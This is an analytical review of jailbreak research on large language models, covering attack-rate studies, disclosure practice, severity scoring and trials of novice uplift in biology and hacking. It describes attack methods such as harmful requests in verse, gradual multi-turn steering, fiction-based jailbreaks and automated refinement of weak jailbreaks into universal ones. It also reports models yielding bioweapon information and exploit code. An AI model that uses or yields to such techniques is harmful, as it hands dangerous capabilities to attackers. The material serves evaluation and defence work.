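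*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models with harmful requests written as verse. Hand-written poems succeeded 62% of the time on average, and requests converted into verse with a standard instruction succeeded about 43% of the time. Rates for some companies' models exceeded 90%. Wei and colleagues had described unusual style as a weakness in 2023. The word "universal" in the title fits some models better than others, and most of the converted requests failed. Each hand-written poem was also made for one request, so it can't be reused as a ready-made prompt for other questions.

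In July 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco researchers had got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. Its headline also includes the claim that attack success rates "hit 88%". That figure closely matches the 88.30% in Cisco's May report, which was for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning and covered all harmful topics. The 88% therefore can't safely be read as a success rate for biology or for any of the three chatbots.

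The table sets out the results. Multi-turn attacks are those in which the attacker can adapt to earlier replies.

| Test | Date | Models | Questions | Attempts and judging | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons | Version 0.5 | 39, unnamed | Standard harmful prompts | With and without a fixed set of attacks; same evaluators | No model did as well under attack |
| Bisconti and colleagues | November 2025 | 25, commercial and open-weight | Weapons, manipulation, cyber-attacks, loss of control | One message per request | 62% for hand-written poems, about 43% for converted requests |
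| Conley and Chang | May 2026 | 15 commercial | Many harmful topics | 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in all; Cisco's own labels | 2.19–64.91% single-turn, 7.89–88.30% multi-turn |
| Cisco, via Constantin | July 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | Biological weapons | Up to five turns | Information obtained from all three |
| Timm and colleagues | July 2026 | Four leading models | 360 on weapons and cyber-attacks | 1,500 prompt designs; three automated scores | Hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol |

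Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits when models look unsafe without them. FAR.AI is a non-profit. Seven of the poetry study's ten authors list DEXAI's Icaro Lab as an affiliation, most alongside a university. Cisco's choice of prompts probably raised its figures, though its commercial interest doesn't make them wrong. Conley and Chang explain that the company chose prompts partly for their high success rates, and they warn against treating the results as estimates of how often attacks succeed in the real world. They also took the success labels from an earlier stage of Cisco's work and did not recheck them.

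Cisco's results are a good reason to test conversations as well as single prompts. GPT-5.4's attack success rate rose from 2.74% with single prompts to 24.68% over several turns, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 18.10% to 73.35%. However, the rate for Amazon's Nova Lite fell from about 64% to 29%. An attacker with several turns could always begin with the single prompt, so more turns can't make the same attack on the same question less successful. The two tests must therefore have differed in their prompts or scoring, which may also explain some of the increase for other models.

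Success also varied greatly by topic. Across the 15 models, multi-turn attacks succeeded 61.33% of the time on murder and 3.70% on bomb threats, although each figure comes from fewer than 80 attacks. A company's rank could change if Cisco used a different mix of topics. With about 466 multi-turn attacks per model, a rate near 12% has a margin of error of roughly three points, so the order of the six models between 11% and 14% means very little.

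FAR.AI's test is the most informative comparison between named companies. Timm and colleagues had a program randomly combine known techniques into 1,000 prompt designs, and an experienced red-teamer specified another 500. They ran the same designs on each company's model through its programming interface, so that the company's own filters applied. Of the random designs, 63 were universal in at least one domain for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the expert's designs, 385 were universal for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Judge error could not plausibly explain a difference between 385 universal designs and none.

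Even so, finding none among 1,000 random designs is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 260. The test also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which FAR.AI says can be particularly effective against the best-defended systems. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which had beaten the classifiers on earlier Claude models, was also excluded. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

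### Why the rates can't be ranked together

Ranking the percentages in the table from highest to lowest would be meaningless. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the old one. A larger trial would give more precise figures, but they would still measure different things.

They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two rates to estimate quantities worth comparing. A rate for one attempt and a rate for the best of 392 attempts don't meet this condition, nor do Cisco's rate for a bare model and a rate for a finished product. The second, measurement validity, requires each test to measure its quantity accurately, using questions that are actually harmful and a judge whose mistakes don't favour one side.

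To compare vendors, testers would have to state what counts as a success, which harmful requests they care about and what resources the attacker has. They would also have to use the same questions, attempt limits and kind of target for every company, and report the judge's errors separately for each model and attack. FAR.AI meets most of these requirements, but it checked the judge on only 100 replies each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. These models rarely gave harmful answers, so the sample probably contained too few successful attacks to show how often the judge misses them in either company's models.

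Chouldechova and colleagues exempt from their critique red-teaming meant only to find examples of failure. If a tester demonstrates a universal jailbreak that produces accurate answers, the company has a problem however often other attacks succeed. Large differences within one well-designed test can also be informative, even when the exact percentages are not.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* observes that there is not yet an agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

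### How a benchmark's score ages

A published benchmark becomes less useful once developers can train against it. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 requests from AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023. Any developer can add those requests to its refusal training, and a model may then refuse them reliably while still answering similar requests it hasn't seen.

Timm and colleagues rewrote the public jailbreaks they collected because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of widely shared prompts. A benchmark that kept the original wording would show a falling ASR even if the underlying weakness remained. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 known jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they generally succeeded less often on newer models. This trend is hard to interpret because it could reflect better safety training, fixes for those particular methods,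 or both.

Newer models don't always resist attacks better. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, an attack that makes one attempt at persuasion succeeded 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 but 7.63% on its successor, Fable 5.1.

Testers can keep a test from going out of date as quickly by keeping some questions and attacks secret and replacing them regularly. FAR.AI held some attacks back and plans to revise its test as attacks and defences change. But a new version of a test may be harder or easier than the last one, so a company's score can change when its model hasn't. To measure progress, testers need to run old and new models on the same version. When FAR.AI did this with Grok 4.3 and 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks the expert found for biology fell from ten to none, while the numbers in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose.

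## What happens after a jailbreak is found

Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can tell the company, publish it or keep it secret. Companies have no common procedure for handling jailbreak reports, and a fix may block the reported wording without removing the underlying weakness. In June 2026, after a report of what Anthropic called a narrow jailbreak reached the US government, the company withdrew its newest models from all customers for nearly three weeks.

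### Who receives the report

Software companies have handled reports of security flaws for decades. The finder usually tells the company privately, the company repairs the code, and the details are published once users can install the repair. Jailbreaks fit this routine badly because there may be no faulty line of code to repair, the same prompt may succeed once and fail the next time, and a jailbreak that works across models affects several companies at once.

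Many attempts to report a jailbreak fail early. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that developers often provide no clear way to reach the right team. Its writers had to contact people they knew on those teams, which most researchers can't do. Companies also told Fire and colleagues that jailbreaks were outside the scope of their bounty programmes.

The CERT Coordination Center published a more detailed record, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). The centre, at Carnegie Mellon University in the US, coordinates reports of flaws that affect several companies. David Kuszmar reported one of the jailbreaks, which he named Inception, and Jacob Liddle reported the other. Inception exploits models' tendency to go along with fiction, while Liddle's method exploits the way earlier turns in a conversation influence later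 replies.

The notice lists eight services as vulnerable to Inception, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All except Meta AI were also vulnerable to Liddle's method. Almost the same wording worked on every service, which the centre took as a sign of a systemic weakness. It considered each jailbreak low in severity on its own, but thought the number of affected services increased the risk. The notice gives no success rates for either method.

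The centre notified five companies on 6 March 2025, seven weeks before it published the notice on 25 April. It notified Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, which gave X seventeen days to respond. According to the notice, various vendors provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. But its entries for individual companies include a statement only from DeepSeek, and the centre recorded that it had received none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X. Microsoft has no entry, although its Copilot is on both lists. Some of these companies may well have fixed the flaws quietly, but the notice doesn't show which.

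DeepSeek replied that the model had invented the "internal parameters" in the report, so no real information had leaked. It called the finding "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an architectural vulnerability, and promised to keep improving its safeguards. The centre then recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by Inception, although the same notice lists it among the affected services. DeepSeek's distinction is reasonable, but if the security team handles only architectural flaws, nobody may be responsible for fixing a jailbreak.

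### Why a fix may not last

Suppose the tester in the film example reports "marmalade" to company A. The quickest fix is to block every message that contains the word. This stops the reported jailbreak within hours, but it also blocks people who want a recipe, and it may miss a misspelling or the German word "Marmelade". The company could instead train a classifier on hundreds of variations of the reported prompt, but that takes longer and protects only against attacks that resemble those variations.

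The company would address the cause more directly by retraining the chatbot to keep endings secret whatever else a message contains. To do this well, it would need to know why "marmalade" had any effect, and it may be unable to find out.

Attackers can also refine a weak jailbreak into a stronger one. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks that used disguises tailored to Anthropic's filters. The company used the findings to improve those filters. The testers also built software that automatically refined a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. An attacker with similar software could start from a wording that a company had just blocked and search for a variant that still worked.

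A reported jailbreak may also still work later because the company lost its fix or never made one. In July 2026, Kuszmar's *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026), an article in IEEE Spectrum, described several weaknesses that he had found across nearly all major language models. In December, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report citing Spectrum, described what followed. According to the report, two of his seven jailbreaks worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked them "resolved" after he reported them. A few days before the company's stock-market flotation, he retried the Inception jailbreak and found that exactly the same prompts still worked. He says that even a crude blocklist would have caught them, and that Anthropic didn't answer his reports.

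If Kuszmar is right, the failure is worse than missing a new variant, because Anthropic already had the wording. But the claim depends on his own test, and if Anthropic never answered him, its explanation is missing. "Resolved" may have meant only that an employee had closed the report. Anthropic had also released many new models since spring 2025, and a fix trained into one model doesn't automatically carry over to the next. The subject of the new test also matters, because Anthropic's strictest classifiers concentrate on weapons. Kuszmar's original tests ranged from illegal drugs to uranium enrichment, and an answer about drugs would reveal less about those classifiers than an answer about enrichment.

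Companies can guard against the return of old jailbreaks by keeping every reported one and running it, along with variants, against each new model before release. Software developers routinely test for old bugs in the same way.

### What bounties pay for

AI Frontiers describes Anthropic's jailbreak programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "locked-down", and its newer channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks as open and friendly to disclosure but unpaid. Anthropic's work on weapons-related jailbreaks includes the public challenge of February 2025 and a later prize of up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak.

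In 2025, OpenAI offered a similar prize for jailbreaking ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that could operate a computer. The bounty covered biology and chemistry, and offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten test questions with one universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several jailbreaks. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which makes the result hard to compare with that of Anthropic's public challenge.

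A prize for the first universal jailbreak rewards the most dangerous kind of finding, but searching for one is financially risky. Someone could spend thousands of dollars on a search, as FAR.AI did with Fable 5, and get nothing if they found only a narrow jailbreak. Yet the government testers' software showed that a weaker jailbreak can lead to a universal one. OpenAI partly addresses this problem with a smaller prize for a collection of narrower methods.

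The programmes also leave some subjects uncovered. Anthropic excludes fraud, scams and general financial crime from its cybersecurity classifiers unless they involve something like malware, and its weapons programme doesn't cover them either. Someone whose jailbreak worked on theft, narcotics and insider trading, as the Ben-Gurion method did, would probably have no paid programme at Anthropic to report it to.

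### How Fable 5 went offline

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while a small group of trusted partners received the less restricted Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

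ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems* reports that Amazon apparently took the finding to Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also reportedly discussed it with US officials, though his concerns were about the capabilities of leading models in general, not just Anthropic's.

On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the government imposed export controls. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in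 the use of export controls on AI. It advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality.

The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government’s Nerves* describes officials as worried that Anthropic's models could wreak havoc on global cybersecurity. Relations were already poor after months of disputes over military use of the models and other issues. Some officials wanted Anthropic to acknowledge that it could have handled the launch and its communication with the White House better.

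Anthropic sent Nicholas Carlini, one of its researchers, to Washington with a team to explain the safeguards. He was a credible choice because he had told colleagues in March that he didn't think the company should release Mythos yet.

The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give some information but not enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also rejects harmless programming tasks more often (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*).

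The 99% figure applies to one technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier handles variants, which an attacker would try next. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic reports that outside researchers from CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI held that view of the old safeguards too, it is hard to see why this one finding justified withdrawing the model. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, also attributes CAISI's verdict to Anthropic, so the public has it only from the company under scrutiny.

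### How serious the finding was

Anthropic argued on 12 June that the government had described "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which amounted to asking the model to fix flaws in a particular codebase. It said the demonstration it had seen identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company warned that if every developer had to withdraw models for this reason, new releases of leading models would essentially stop. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

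By 30 June, Anthropic had more evidence. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit code, which the first statement hadn't mentioned. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether any of the eight needed a jailbreak to write the code. This matters because a capability isn't freely available if every company's safeguards are supposed to block it.

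Anthropic also said its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. In the film example, company A might block questions about which characters appear in the last scene. Someone who got one of those questions answered would have bypassed the classifier without learning the ending. Anthropic placed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June in this minor category.

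Some security specialists agreed. Willison quoted an assessment that the prompts worked "because they were defensive requests". On this view, a company can't remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking the repairs, which defenders do every day.

The comparison with other models is good evidence that the code in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about the technique itself, because the vulnerabilities were easy and Fable 5 might still have an advantage on hard ones. Ruling that out would require testing the technique on code with flaws that only the strongest models can find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but doesn't describe such a test.

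### A common scale for severity

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

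Assessors score a jailbreak on four things and add the scores: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can obtain it. Assessors may raise the resulting level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, if no fix is likely soon or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with others.

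If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide, scoring stops at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell when no other tool could would have been serious, but today it would rate CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

Under this rule, the Amazon finding would also rate CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison is right. Anthropic therefore helped write a scale whose first test repeats its own defence. The principle is still sound, because the danger of an answer depends on what attackers can already do. But assessors should compare the jailbreak only with what other models provide without being jailbroken. If they also counted what jailbroken rivals provide, several poorly protected models could make one another's flaws look harmless.

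Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams have used for two decades to rate software flaws. Software flaws are easier to score in one respect, since a given version of a program either contains the flaw or doesn't. A jailbreak's success rate may fall from 30% one week to 3% the next, after the company adjusts a classifier.

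The proposal has since spread beyond Anthropic's partners. Kumari reported in *Explained* in November 2026 that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had released the first version of a framework for measuring jailbreak severity. Like Anthropic's draft, the framework deals with cybersecurity safeguards, so a universal jailbreak for biology would still need a different scale.

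Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. It is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and it has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. It hasn't set public deadlines for fixing less severe jailbreaks, which will presumably make up most reports.

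### Claims that nobody has confirmed

Some people who find a jailbreak announce it on social media before anyone else has tested it. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher known for jailbreaking new models soon after their release, claimed in June to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by using several AI agents. He later published what he described as the model's system prompt, the instructions that Anthropic gives it. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic hasn't confirmed that the prompt is genuine and says his examples don't prove a real jailbreak of its core safety systems. Even a genuine system prompt would be weak evidence of a jailbreak, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't try to stop Claude revealing them.

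In July, Pliny made a much larger claim, which remains unverified, to have a method that worked on all models. FAR.AI failed to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol that month, but this doesn't refute Pliny's claim because FAR.AI deliberately used a basic set of attacks. Confirming the claim would require an independent test of each model on many forbidden questions, rather than screenshots of a few striking answers.

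### Whether to publish the method

The security community generally favours publishing software flaws after the developer has had time to repair them. Anthropic endorses this practice for software because it believes defenders gain more than attackers from knowing what to fix. The argument is weaker for jailbreaks of commercial chatbots. A business that learns of a flaw in software it uses can install the repair or switch the program off, but only the chatbot's developer can fix a jailbreak, and Anthropic considers jailbreaks harder to fix than ordinary software flaws.

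Publishing the jailbreak also makes it more dangerous, because anyone can copy the prompt. The effect is smaller for open-weight models, whose refusals attackers can already remove easily.

Keeping a jailbreak secret also has drawbacks. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) describes the leading companies' guardrails as "surprisingly easy to break", so an attacker may well discover a method that its first finder kept quiet. If finders publish nothing, other companies may not learn that a jailbreak also works on their models, and outsiders can't check whether a fix worked.

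Public attention also seems to make companies act. AI Frontiers argues that external pressure, rather than the severity of the risk, explains why Anthropic's cyber channel is more open than its weapons programme. Anthropic had a new classifier in place within three weeks of a government order that had shut down its newest product, whereas Kuszmar says Inception still worked on Claude more than a year and a half after the CERT Coordination Center told the company about it. These two cases are consistent with public attention making companies act, but they differ in too many ways to prove it.

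Finders can create much of this pressure without publishing a prompt. They can name the affected services, give the date of each report, and publish the success rate on a stated number of questions before and after the fix. They would give the exact wording to the companies and to a trusted tester, who could repeat the attack on later models. The CERT Coordination Center's notice named the services and gave the dates, but included no success rates or test after the fix. Retesting Inception on each new Claude model would have shown whether the problem was resolved.

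## What unskilled users gain in controlled trials

A jailbreak helps an unskilled person do something dangerous only if the person gets an answer, the answer is correct, and the person can act on it. Trials suggest that beginners can often get answers from weakly guarded models, and that these answers are increasingly good. Acting on them is much harder. In the largest laboratory trial, 5.2% of novices who used AI models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. But those models date from mid-2025, and newer ones are more capable.

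### Whether a beginner can get an answer

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, asked 92 people to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story, which it would normally refuse to do. Half rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or less out of 10, and the researchers counted them as novices. All 92 had used ChatGPT before, but the researchers showed them no examples of jailbreaks and let them try as often as they liked.

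Thirty-nine of the 46 novices and 11 of the 46 more knowledgeable participants began by asking outright, and all of these requests failed. Many novices then succeeded by disguising their purpose, and some used an approach that the researchers had not found among 448 jailbreaks collected online. The more knowledgeable participants generally got more detailed answers and succeeded more often, while some novices never succeeded. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, but this made no statistically significant difference.

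The experiment shows that beginners could overcome one refusal by GPT-3.5, an early chatbot that has long been superseded. The task was to write fake news, which takes no specialist knowledge, and a participant who succeeded did not necessarily have a method that would work on other questions.

A beginner may not need to write the prompts. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) had AI models jailbreak other models without supervision. For 97.14% of the 70 requests, at least one pairing of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm rating. Claude 4 Sonnet, the most resistant target, gave such answers for only 2.86%.

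Beginners can also copy a published jailbreak, as Fire and colleagues did with the Reddit method. Neither route is certain to work against the best-guarded systems, which experts at the UK AI Security Institute took hours to break.

### Whether the answer is correct

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well a person or model answers practical questions about laboratory methods and failed experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, 172 of which require images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Human experts scored 21.1% on the 107 text-only questions.

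That score looks low partly because the marking is strict. To get a question right, a person must pick out every true statement from a list and no false ones, so an expert can know a good deal about a question and still get no credit. Someone guessing at random on a list of five statements would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting it right.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions from the same test in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. This suggests that leading models can answer many specialised questions correctly, though a jailbreak may make them less competent. That loss seems to shrink as models improve.

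The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need. It doesn't cover laboratory work. Experts wrote its questions, and they know which details matter and what to call them. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details to mention or notice when the reply is wrong.

### Novices with models on biology tests

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices could get these correct answers from models. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Their 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could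 program, and each typically did one task under one condition. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

Novices with models did better than novices without them on seven of the eight sets. On the VCT they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without models and 22.2% for experts. On a test about human pathogens they scored 41.3%, compared with 10.4% for novices without models and 31.0% for experts. Their lead over the experts is less impressive than it looks, because the experts could use the internet but had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and many of the novices had longer.

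The exception was a long virology task on which novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. Everyone doing that task received the key scientific paper in advance, so there was less for a model to find. The researchers also accidentally omitted part of the instructions for this task, and some models refused to help with it.

Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2%, while novices with models scored 25.3%. Some participants presumably rejected correct advice or asked poor questions. Novices were also overconfident, though their confidence matched their accuracy better when they had models. Answers they said they were completely sure of earned an average score of about 45% with models and 35% without.

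### What "4.16 times" means

Zhang and colleagues' summary says that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. If p₁ is the success rate with a model and p₀ the rate without one,

odds ratio = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

Even after statistical adjustment, accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5% to a little over 17%.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a simpler measure:

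U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

U is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it, so it has no units and researchers can compare it across tasks. But it can mislead when few people succeed unaided. If a model raised the success rate from 2 to 6 in 1,000 people, U would be 3. If it raised the rate from 300 to 600 in 1,000, U would be only 2, even though 300 more people would succeed, compared with 4 more in the first case. If nobody could do the task alone, U would be infinite even if only one person managed it with the model. A trial should therefore report both success rates as well as their ratio.

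The word "uplift" can mislead too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

### What the participants said about safeguards

The models in Zhang and colleagues' trial had safeguards. According to the paper's summary, 89.6% of participants with models "reported little difficulty" in obtaining dual-use information. According to the body of the paper, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming the safeguards. The researchers used language models and other software to analyse what participants had written, so some of the 89.6% may never have mentioned safeguards. Those participants would fit the second description but not the first.

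The figure is therefore weak evidence that novices can jailbreak models. The VCT excludes explicitly hazardous material, so the models may have had little reason to refuse its questions. But the figure suggests that the safeguards of 2025 left much dual-use biology available to anyone who asked. Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5 blocked almost all biology when it launched in June 2026, so a repeat of the trial with that model could have produced very different results.

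### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of whether novices can act on information from AI models. Active Site, the organisation behind the trial, recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models as well as the internet, and gave the other 76 only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

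The tasks were harmless stand-ins for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants first took a test of measuring small volumes of liquid. The core sequence was then to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, and a separate task was to measure a quantity of RNA. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

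The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Later releases such as GPT-5 were added during the trial. The models' safety classifiers were off, so filters did not block the novices' requests as they might on a public chatbot.

Four people with models (5.2% of that group) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, but with so few successes the true ratio could plausibly lie between 0.24 and 2.62. There is no evidence here that models helped people complete the sequence, but the range includes the possibility that they more than doubled the success rate.

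Other measures were somewhat more favourable to the models. On the cell task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but was significant among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, where the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, more people in the model group reached the step. Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes "a positive trend" that was not statistically significant.

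After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices would succeed using the internet, the best estimate is that 28 would succeed with AI, with a range of 15 to 52. This analysis deserves less weight than the planned comparison because they chose it after the trial. The estimate applies to single tasks, so it doesn't mean that 1.42 times as many people would complete a whole project.

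Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size expecting success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Success was rarer than expected, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The funding also matters a little because one funder was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the three companies that made the models. The Forum had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. According to the paper, the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered their main measures in advance, which makes it harder to bias the results.

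A much smaller trial points towards a benefit. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US who had never done wet-lab work, and asked them to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five people using ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five using only the internet. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap that large in its favour about a quarter of the time. An expert helped anyone who got stuck, and the paper gives conflicting figures for how many of the internet group succeeded after a second attempt. The team call it a pilot study and don't claim to have established an effect.

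### The developers' own trials

Amazon tested written plans with a far larger group, asking 527 non-experts to plan fictional attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Participants in the first three groups had taken at least one relevant college course, because the researchers thought people with no training couldn't use technical guidance.

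Some participants wrote plans with a search engine on the first day, and some of these returned on a second day to revise their plans with an unreleased AI model. Others had access to the model from the start. This let the researchers measure separately how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one. Experts rated the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

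Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least gain. Amazon then added training examples and filters aimed at the problem, and reports that the model no longer exceeded the threshold when the team retested it.

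In the trial, experts judged that 69% of the chemical plans and 19% of the biological plans written with the model reached expert level as instruction, yet the model did not materially improve either set of plans. A model can give excellent instruction and still provide little uplift if people can find much of the same information with a search engine.

Nobody carried out any of these plans, so the experts could only estimate whether they would work. The researchers concede that this makes the exercise artificial. They also compared the experts' estimates with the success rate of real plots. For radiological attacks, the experts gave plans written with the model a 23% chance of delivering a weapon, while 3 of 42 known plots (7%) had done so. Forty-two plots is a very small sample, and the comparison leaves out the plans people wrote without the model, so it doesn't isolate the model's contribution.

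Gupta and colleagues also summarise earlier trials. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild improvement, which was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Anthropic found no significant improvement in a trial of 30 people that year, even though one group used a version of Claude 3 trained only to be helpful. In 2025, Anthropic reported that plans were 2.53 times as good with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as good with Claude Sonnet 4, but each group had only eight to ten people. Zhang and colleagues say this kind of result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Opus 4. A separate Anthropic laboratory trial of eight people found no evidence of a benefit.

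Trials on subjects other than weapons are harder to find. Meta tested whether Llama 3 405B helped people with hacking challenges, and *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports no significant improvement for novices or experts. No novice completed all the phases of a challenge, even with the model's help. Everyone worked without the model first and then with it, so practice should have made the model look more useful, but greater time pressure in the second stage, among other features of the test, had the opposite effect. Llama 3 is now more than two years old, so the result is a poor guide to how much today's models could help a novice hacker.

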